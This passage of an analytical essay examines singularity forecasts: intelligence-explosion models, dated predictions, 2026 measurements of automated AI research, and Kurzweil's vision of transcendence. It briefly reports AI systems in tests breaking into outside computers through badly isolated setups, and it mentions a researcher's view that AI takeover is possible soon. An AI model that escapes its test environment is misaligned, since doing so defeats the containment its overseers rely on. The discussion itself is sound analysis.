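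That leaves less disagreement than the titles suggest. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth would be sustained until machines are many times more intelligent than people. Nearly everything in his paper is compatible with a tenfold acceleration of research that later levels off. The remaining dispute is over two technical questions that nobody can answer well yet, namely how many rounds of improvement would come before returns fall too low and how long each round would take.

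### What is missing from the argument

Nothing in Good's reasoning, Chalmers's three steps or the growth equation implies that superintelligent machines would benefit people, for example by ending poverty or treating them kindly. Chalmers leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He also thinks that as the ability to design machines rises, the ability to do science is more likely to rise with it than the ability to be happy.

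Immortality does not appear in the premises either, and human merger with machines appears only as a possible route to AI+. Chalmers mentions that people with computer implants might be the first to pass the present human level, and he counts them as AI+ if they are intelligent enough. But he expects the biological part of an enhanced brain to hold it back, so that machines with no biological part would eventually take the lead. The explosion could then go ahead without any humans taking part.

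## Can the prediction be tested, and how has it fared?

Evidence can count against a forecast only if its author has specified a measurable outcome and a date. Writers on the singularity have often given only one of the two. Claims about accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion also differ in how easily evidence could contradict them.

### What would count against each claim

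Accelerating change is the easiest claim to test, once someone names a quantity. If computing power per dollar grows exponentially or faster, its doubling time should stay the same or shrink, so a decade of lengthening doubling times would be evidence against the claim. But "technology as a whole" has no unit. When processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, a believer could point to the number of transistors instead, and anyone free to choose the measure afterwards will find one that is still rising. Passing the test also wouldn't show that a sudden change is coming, because exponential growth can be slow. A blog post from Princeton's CITP, a centre for the study of technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

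The prediction horizon is the hardest of the three claims to test, and nobody can test it before superintelligence exists, because it is about what comes afterwards. After that, one detailed forecast that came true would refute the strong form, in which the future is absolutely unpredictable. But a defender could say that the forecast was a lucky guess or that the machines were not yet superintelligent enough. Failed forecasts would be weak evidence for the claim, since people also fail to predict ordinary decades. A milder version can be tested now: if one-year forecasts of AI progress became steadily less accurate as AI improved, a horizon might be approaching. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects the automation of AI research to lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.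 Only his forecast of automation can be tested, not what follows it.

According to the intelligence explosion hypothesis, if AI does nearly all AI research while the number of chips and people stays roughly fixed, each doubling of capability should take less time than the one before. Steady or lengthening doubling times under those conditions would count against the hypothesis. Slow progress cannot refute it while people still do much of the work. Researchers can, however, estimate the returns to research in advance, and reliable estimates below the threshold for accelerating progress would make an explosion much less likely. Some versions of the claim can be tested sooner than others. Chalmers allows a few centuries, so no living reader could see his argument fail. Someone who expects automated software research to compress years of progress into months could be proved wrong by 2030.

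Even the bolder version is hard to check. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, warns in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that research is unlikely to be automated in one recognisable event, and that most of the automation will happen out of public view. The economist Noah Smith asks in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* whether anyone could tell an explosion from the progress already under way. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. A fair test therefore needs a measure and a threshold that both sides accept beforehand.

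### The dated forecasts

Several well-known writers did commit themselves to dates.

| Forecast | What was due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, about 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as "more probable than not" | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity in 2021 | Did not happen |
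| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Three years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A singularity in 2045 | Nineteen years left |

Two of the five dates, Good's and Yudkowsky's, have passed without the event. Good's miss is slightly less damaging because he gave odds only a little better than even, and a forecaster who does that should be wrong nearly half the time. One miss doesn't show that his odds were unreasonable, but it gives no reason to trust them either.

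Vinge named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines within thirty years for the past thirty years. A prediction like that can never fail, because its date keeps moving. Vinge also said that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Instead, the number of transistors on the best chips kept rising for another two decades, and AI programs now help to design them. Vinge's signs that a singularity *was* approaching are less useful. He expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace quickly, but ordinary automation and better communications would have the same effects.

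Vinge did not say how to measure "greater-than-human" intelligence. In September 2026, an OpenAI system of about 10,000 agents working together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. A reader who thinks superhuman mathematics is enough could say that Vinge's forecast came true four years before its deadline, but it has not yet come true if one system must surpass people at nearly everything.

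Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has a clearer test than his forecast for 2045. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that set out how judges would hold long conversations with the machine and with people. The 2045 forecast has no such rules. Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. One can check a billionfold rise in computations per second, but whether that amounts to a billion times the intelligence depends on the choice of measure, as does much of the argument about growth.

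### The infinity of 13 November 2026

One forecast in this family had an exact date, and the date has just gone by. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

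where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is almost exactly the runaway form 1/(T − t), and N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. The reasoning behind it was much like that of Kremer's model, in which population and technology feed each other's growth.

For 2020 the bracket is 6.87. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives 6.74, and dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives 26.6 billion people. The real population was about 7.8 billion.

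| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

Thirty years after publication, the curve was still within 6% of the actual figure, and until then growth had been slightly ahead of it. But neither its fit to past data nor its successful predictions showed that it would hold to the end, where nearly all of its extraordinary growth lay.

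The equation's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. By 1990 the equation required growth of 2.7% a year, but the real rate was about 1.8% and falling. The total still looked right only because a lower growth rate takes years to change a large total. For AI, this means that the time each successive doubling takes is more informative than the latest score.

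The prediction failed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, not because hunger or crowding stopped population growth. One link in the loop from technology to population broke while the others held. This doesn't prove that AI progress will do the same, since copying software doesn't depend on anyone wanting children. But anyone who extrapolates a runaway curve has to check each link in the mechanism separately, including links that have held for two thousand years.

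### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Until recently, there was little evidence from AI to check the prediction against, because no machine did a noticeable share of AI research. Machines now do, and there are several measurements from 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. This horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take experts a few seconds, and now they can complete some that take hours or days. The time horizon, at least, has therefore grown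 faster than exponentially.

If the present doubling time lasted, by the middle of 2028 AI systems would complete tasks that take an expert several months. Chan and colleagues, who make this extrapolation, call it tentative, and the population curve is a good reason to treat it that way.

Real research is messier than a benchmark. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction novelist, examines OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks for the first seven months of 2026. The company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and about 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam points out that benchmarks suggested the models of that period should achieve the same 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

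OpenAI's result fell even further short of one well-known forecast. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated that by July 2026 the leading systems would succeed at 80% of tasks of around 11 hours, 44 times as long as OpenAI's 15 minutes. Forecasters at the project say that events have followed the scenario more closely than they expected, but Naam replies that OpenAI's data do not support this. He grants that OpenAI's researchers do different tasks from those in METR's benchmark, so these ratios are crude. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that the benchmark horizons applied to research inside a laboratory would have greatly overestimated progress there.

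Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The reports also say that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Naam gives a more skeptical reading of an Anthropic chart, in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none with full autonomy. These figures are compatible if people still set the direction of nearly all the work.

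Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. These judgments have often seemed the hardest part of research for machines. They also describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and a laboratory also has to decide which questions deserve a year of work. Still, these results weaken the view that AI can only carry out other people's ideas. They also matter for the shortage of chips, because a researcher who picks better experiments can run fewer of them.

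The most discussed measurement is of the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. METR staff, who had extensive access to the company's internal data, concluded in early November that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it, as Smith reports.

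Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, describes the reaction in *Iron Makes Iron*. Some people in AI safety wrote that the findings made them feel physically ill, while sceptics complained of a lack of rigour or argued that spending on computing power was growing even faster than capabilities. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

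Several forecasters nonetheless brought their dates forward. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviews their changes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He sees a little under a 50% chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz suspects that many of his colleagues changed their forecasts only because they had not believed what the companies had been telling them for months. Whatever the cause, these forecasts have the advantage that they can be tested soon, unlike Good's and Kurzweil's, which could not be tested for decades.

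### Why faster is not yet self-sustaining

A doubled pace is large, but it doesn't show that the loop can keep itself going. A simple sum makes the difference clear. Suppose people make one unit of progress a year, and each unit of progress lets AI add R more units. If R is 0.5, the first unit brings half a unit, which brings a quarter, and so on, and the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

If each improvement leads to R further improvements, and R is below 1, then each improvement people make leads to 1/(1 − R) improvements in total, counting itself. AI therefore multiplies what people do by a fixed amount. When R is one half, for example, AI doubles the pace of progress and the pace stays doubled, but progress would die away if people stopped working. The total has no limit only when R reaches 1, because each improvement then leads to at least one more.

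Naam estimates from the best current data that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That would put R in the sum between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would raise the pace by 11% to 25%. METR's guess implies a larger effect. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised Anthropic's pace by 80%, which would put R at about 0.44. But the sum assumes that the loop has had time to settle. If the loop has only just crossed the threshold, the pace might also be 1.8 times the old pace and still rising. A single measurement of the pace cannot distinguish these cases, and a series of measurements can do so only if chips and staff are not growing at the same time.

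*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls acceleration self-sustaining when AI can speed up progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. At present both are growing. METR ruled out a change in the growth rate of training compute, which is a useful step but doesn't meet this condition, because training compute still grew and the computing power for experiments may have grown too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction. It finds good support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far automation will accelerate AI.

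Naam's strongest evidence, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. That is about seven doublings in token use for two-thirds of a doubling in experiments. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

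Progress also depends on the quality of experiments, though. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips cannot run many more experiments, however clever its agents are, but it can run better ones, and there is some evidence that AI is becoming good at choosing them. The estimate is also limited by its age. Naam published it in September, when OpenAI's data on research tasks went only to July. Closing a shortfall of five to ten times would take 2.3 to 3.3 doublings. If the strength of the loop doubled every three months, as METR's time horizon does, that would take 7 to 10 months. Nobody has shown that it rises that fast, and Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent it.

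Naam's second argument is that large teams of AI agents finish many problems sooner but gain little on the hardest ones. He is replying to defenders of an explosion, who often imagine millions of AI researchers working together. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. In the experiments he collects, the gains from larger teams flatten even faster than these power laws suggest, although he concedes that there are few such experiments. He thinks a self-sustaining loop would need conceptual breakthroughs, which more agents of the same kind may not produce.

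The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the other side, in a passage that Smith quotes. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where answers are checkable, persistence helps, and AI went from hopeless to better than the best humans within a few years. He reckons that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person, with no nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much in a week. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find. Both views could be right, because Patel is arguing about how good automated researchers will become, while Garicano and Imas are arguing about how much is left for them to find easily.

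### A forecast with its conditions attached

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) is perhaps the clearest attempt so far to state the hypothesis in a form that could be proved wrong. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and they consider only software.

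The argument starts with the number of researchers AI could supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, the models could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands today. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models.

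Whether such a workforce's progress would keep accelerating depends on r, the returns to research effort. This is the ratio λ/β from the growth equation, so r is above 1 exactly when φ is. The paper takes its values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging over the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these averages, if software efficiency now doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

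The forecast gives a number for what will happen if AI automates all of AI research, r stays at its estimated level, and no other bottleneck appears. If a company fully automated its research and its pace had hardly changed two years later, at least one of the other conditions would have to be false. The forecasters say that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are likely approaching it, and that the start of an explosion still needs a precise definition.

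Of the conditions, the value of λ is the most doubtful. Naam objects that at 1.40, doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The usual assumption is the reverse, that researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts. With λ at a more ordinary 0.8 and β unchanged, r would be 0.79 and there would be no explosion. Chan and colleagues themselves say the estimates may be too high because computing power grew rapidly during the period of the data, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. The ranges of uncertainty are also wide, and for two of the three fields the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The estimates could also be too low, since most leave out improvements that come after a model's main training.

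Training time is another weak point. By the paper's figures, the third doubling would take 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, but a training run for a leading model can last three months or more. Ord's paper for Forethought calls this delay the generation time. The authors suggest that companies could keep improving one model without retraining it from the start, but acknowledge that nobody knows how far this would go. They also find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would slow progress, and no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

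Like von Foerster's equation, this model eventually reaches infinity. The same figures imply infinite software quality about 19 months after full automation, only about two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues do not forecast this, and they note that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. Their prediction covers a period well before the infinity, and von Foerster's equation also worked in such a period. Companies could settle part of the question by reporting how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring these reports.

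### Has the singularity already begun?

In 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the singularity may already be here, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Musk pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. Whether Musk and Altman are right depends on how they define the singularity.

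If "singularity" means accelerating change, the claim is true of AI, since the doubling time of METR's time horizon has more than halved. But acceleration has no clear starting date. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are. He thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

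Live Science itself defines the singularity as the threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's course. By that definition it has not begun, because OpenAI and METR still publish trends that people can extend and check. Mowshowitz would also have no basis for giving odds for 2027 if the future were already unpredictable. The break-ins did surprise people, but Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, attributes them to badly isolated test systems. A surprise with such an ordinary explanation is little evidence that the threshold has been reached.

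A third reading is that recursive self-improvement has started. Much depends on the definition, as METR (2026) observes, because some people use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to its own improvement, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. On the loose definition, Musk and Altman are right. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and in 2025 Altman had already spoken of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, according to Transformer. Crowcroft replies that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and in computing since the first compilers. This comparison understates the change, because compilers have never chosen which experiment to run next. On the strict definition, the claim lacks support, and in September Altman's colleague Pachocki put his name to a paper that places the threshold in the future.

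The remaining question is whether superintelligence has arrived. Naam has doubts about an explosion, but he accepts that narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is appearing in the most formal parts of mathematics. The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the broader claim "laughable", because Good's idea was of a machine that surpasses people at everything they do with their minds. Marcus is right by that standard for now. Seth told Live Science that AI systems are very good at particular things, such as coding or mathematical proofs, but not nearly as good at doing things in the real world.

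## What does the vision of transcendence promise, and what does it assume?

In the vision of transcendence, humans overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. A machine that surpassed people at everything would not by itself make anyone younger, wiser or happier. People who hold this vision are usually transhumanists, who think that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Kurzweil has given the fullest account of the vision and the most elaborate argument for it.

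### What Kurzweil promises

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to reverse ageing from inside the body. Billions more in the brain's capillaries will extend human intelligence until only a small fraction of each mind is biological. People will take on different bodies in virtual reality, and nobody will be able to draw a line between human and machine. Intelligence will then reorganise the matter around it into computers and spread outward, at the speed of light or faster, until it fills the universe.

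The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024), makes much the same promises. It again starts from a history of the universe in six stages, and it has a chapter titled "Life is getting exponentially better". According to the publisher's summary, by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI, which will make them a million times more intelligent.

The promise about ageing depends on reaching "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life expectancy by at least a year every year. Someone who can expect to live another 30 years could then still expect at least 30 more a year later. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Kurzweil says that people who look after their health will reach this point between 2029 and 2035, and that their risk of dying will then stop rising with age. In 2001 he had expected life expectancy to be growing that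 fast within ten years, which did not happen.

People who stopped ageing would still die eventually, because they would face a constant risk of death. If that risk stayed at one in a thousand a year, close to that of a young adult in a rich country, they would live another 1,000 years on average, and about 37% would live longer than that. Kurzweil claims that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, which Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) calls one of his most epic claims. This is simple arithmetic if medicine stops ageing, so all the difficulty is in stopping it.

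### From computer chips to destiny

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) begins his argument with computers. He plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy on 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the 1890 American census. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Over that period, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, the only one of these technologies that Moore's law describes.

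To explain the pattern, Kurzweil proposes a law of accelerating returns. An evolutionary process uses the results of each stage to produce the next, so it speeds up, and its success attracts more resources, so it speeds up further. He puts this into a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that both computing power per dollar and the growth of knowledge are proportional to it. Then

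W′ = kW

and knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers, N, is also growing exponentially, the equation becomes

W′ = kNW

and growth becomes double exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil prints has the square of time in the exponent and rises more slowly than this, but his equations do give a double exponential.)

Kurzweil in effect sets φ to exactly 1 in the growth equation for an intelligence explosion. He assumes that better tools always exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Any acceleration beyond an ordinary exponential then comes from spending, which cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

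Next, Kurzweil extends the law from computers to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured in years of progress at the rate of 2000, the twenty-first century would then contain about

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

years, while the twentieth contained only about 20. This is the source of his well-known claim that we will see twenty thousand years of progress in a single century. The sum is correct, but it all follows from the assumed doubling, and no instrument measures a "year of progress".

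He then extends the law to the history of life, on the grounds that technology continues biological evolution. His evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, that plots how long ago each one happened against how long the next took to arrive. The points fall roughly on a straight line. But both scales are logarithmic, so the line means that each gap is a roughly constant fraction of the time remaining until the present. The pace of milestones therefore follows the curve 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at T, rather than an exponential, and T is about the date when the chart is drawn. A historian in 1900 who knew the recent past best would have drawn a similar line ending in 1900. Kurzweil points out that fifteen separate lists of milestones give the same result, but modern authors compiled all of them, looking back from about the same date.

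Finally, Kurzweil extends the vision to the cosmos. He divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a final epoch in which "the universe wakes up". Each epoch stores and processes information using what the previous one produced. He describes the spread of intelligence through the universe as the universe's destiny.

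Partway through this argument, Kurzweil moves from description to evaluation. He defines order as how well information fits a purpose, and for evolution the purpose is survival, so a tapeworm counts as highly ordered. But in the same essay he writes that evolution moves towards greater beauty, creativity and love, as well as greater complexity and intelligence. His data on computers and milestones don't measure beauty or love. He also calls evolution the purpose of life and the singularity the goal of our civilisation. Someone could accept all his curves and still think that turning the galaxies into computers would destroy something valuable.

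Kurzweil anticipates the complaint, saying that words such as "destiny" describe the end result and are not the basis of his predictions, which rest on the dynamics of technology and on economic competition. A slightly more intelligent product sells better, so companies keep making more intelligent products. This is a fair defence of the forecast about computers, but it doesn't support the claim that what emerges will be more loving, because competition rewards companies for making what sells. Kurzweil also concedes in the 2005 book that the singularity will increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations and that its story is therefore unfinished, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a destiny.

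### Do such curves flatten?

The physicist Theodore Modis condensed those lists of milestones into 28 clusters of events. Kurzweil reproduces these clusters as evidence, but Modis draws the opposite conclusion. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling.

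Modis's simplest argument concerns the "knee", the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that technology was just reaching it. Modis says the knee of an S-curve can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, because an S-curve falls below the matching exponential by the same percentage that it has climbed towards its ceiling. At 1% the two curves are nearly identical, but at 13% an observer can see that growth is no longer exponential. From that point there is room to grow by a factor of 1/0.13, or a little under eight, so *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* puts the growth still to come after Kurzweil's knee at about one order of magnitude.

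Kurzweil had already answered in 2001 that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, so a series of S-curves can add up to a continuing exponential. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He also accepts an ultimate limit, set by the amount of computation that matter and energy can support, but thinks civilisation will not approach it this century.

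The reply depends on when new technologies arrive. Suppose each one has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last. If one arrives every 20 years, computing power doubles every two years. If the next takes 40 years, the average pace halves, and if none arrives, growth stops. The four successful changes so far are encouraging, but they don't guarantee a fifth.

Modis's argument has a weakness too. A true exponential has no knee, as Seth's remark about exponential curves implies, and where the curve appears to bend depends on the graph's scale. If Kurzweil was wrong to see a knee in 2005, Modis cannot use its position to work out how much growth was left.

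The record since then doesn't fit either Modis's or Kurzweil's view well. Thorstad's transistor figures amount to 25 doublings between 1972 and 2022. At that pace, the number on the best chips grew about 360-fold between 2005 and 2022, far more than the factor of ten that Modis's argument would allow if it applied to chips. But this growth only matches the old pace of Moore's law, so on this measure there has been no acceleration. Kurzweil also expected a change of technology by 2019, but AI companies still use silicon integrated circuits. These figures count transistors rather than calculations per dollar, so they test Kurzweil's curve only roughly.

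Modis has a stronger case about technology as a whole. Modis calculated that if the exponential pattern in the milestones had continued, 2025 alone would have brought more of them than the entire twentieth century. That century included antibiotics, nuclear weapons, the computer and the discovery of the structure of DNA. AI made remarkable progress in 2025, but it would be hard to list more milestones for that year than for the whole century.

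### Older versions of the hope

Long before computers, other writers had moved from a record of progress to a promise about human life. The French mathematician Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from arrest during the Revolution. He divided history into ten epochs and placed the last in the future, when he expected inequality between nations to disappear and the human lifespan to lengthen with no limit that anyone could specify. He added that people would not become immortal, much as Kurzweil distinguishes living as long as we want from living for ever.

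In a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a mathematical law of acceleration, based partly on the world's coal output, which had doubled about every ten years since 1840. In a 1909 essay he suggested that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. By his reckoning, the mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last about 17 and the next about four, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. The result depends on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same rule applied to months gives an electrical phase of only five years. Adams also shows that someone can believe in acceleration without welcoming it, since he wrote about the new forces with more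 dread than hope.

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came closer to Kurzweil's six epochs. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, which his friends published in 1955 after his death, matter gives rise to life, life to thought, and thinking minds gradually converge on a final unity that he called the Omega Point. Teilhard openly treated this direction as a matter of faith as well as science.

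By the late 1980s the hope had become a programme. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell founded the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988. The people around it called themselves Extropians, from a word they used for the opposite of entropy, or disorder. The principles More wrote for them included boundless expansion and self-transformation. These principles are values rather than forecasts, and the Extropians presented them that way. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil thanks More for reviewing its treatment of technology and philosophy.

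Singularitarians made the singularity their goal. In principles published in 2000, Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works towards it, which excluded anyone who expected superintelligence but dreaded it. That year he also helped to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil uses the word for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. But he also says that truly understanding it changes a person's view of life, which suggests that anyone who remains unmoved has not understood it. Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence, but he later decided that building it with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, and he now campaigns to stop it.

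### The vision today

The heads of two leading AI companies have published essays about the future they hope to bring about. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman writes that the transition has already started and that people will find it surprisingly easy to live through.

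| Subject | Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | Amodei, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and disease | People live as long as they want | Most diseases end and lifespans double to about 150 | AI may develop cures, but there is no promise about ageing |
| Merger with machines | Complete | Not part of the forecast | Slow and optional, with some people choosing to "plug in" |
| Mind uploading | Expected | Possible in principle, but later than the period he discusses | Not discussed |
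| Space | Intelligence fills the universe | Set aside | Colonisation might begin in the mid-2030s |
| Work and wealth | Rapid growth in wealth | Gains for poor countries, then a new kind of economy | Whole classes of jobs disappear and people find new ones |

Amodei deliberately leaves out the cosmic history and the idea of destiny, and barely mentions mind uploading. He dislikes describing technical goals in religious terms, and he complains that talk of uploaded minds and space travel brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable. He also rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because cells grow at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, and laws and habits slow change.

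Amodei bases his forecast on an argument about bottlenecks instead of Kurzweil's universal law. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as a new gene-editing tool. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, so he concludes that more talent would speed them up at least tenfold. Because experiments still take time, he forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years rather than one.

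Amodei, however, extrapolates human lifespan much as Kurzweil does. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century of progress might double it again. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mainly from preventing early deaths, especially of children. Once nearly all children survive, little more can be gained that way, and the next doubling would require control over ageing itself. Amodei mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. A 50% increase would raise a life expectancy of 75 to about 112.

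Altman's essay is shorter and contains less argument. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and writes that with these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. But he expects people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, whereas Kurzweil claims that most of our experience will move into virtual reality.

The newer vision is more modest about human nature but no less value-laden. Amodei says openly that his vision reflects values and political choices that some people will reject. He hopes, for example, that democracies will use AI to gain a lasting military advantage over autocracies, which is a political goal rather than a technical prediction.

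### Control and a share of the gains

The full vision requires an intelligence explosion and at least four further premises: that the systems stay controllable or benevolent, that people share the gains, that a person who merges with a machine or uploads their mind is still the same person, and that such a life is better. Even if each of these is likely, all of them together may be unlikely. For illustration, if the explosion had an 80% chance of happening, and each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the full vision would have about a 33% chance.

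Kurzweil's position on control is hard to pin down. In the 2001 essay he says that progress will get out of our control and that people only imagine they could pull the plug. In the 2005 book he says that superhuman intelligences will look like "our devoted servants", and that serving us will take up only a trivial part of their power. His reason is that they will grow out of human civilisation and respect their origins. But that origin doesn't guarantee that they will serve us, and whether greater intelligence brings better values is a separate dispute. Kurzweil's better answer is that people will merge with the machines, leaving no separate party to control. His argument for safety then depends on the claim that the merged beings are really us.

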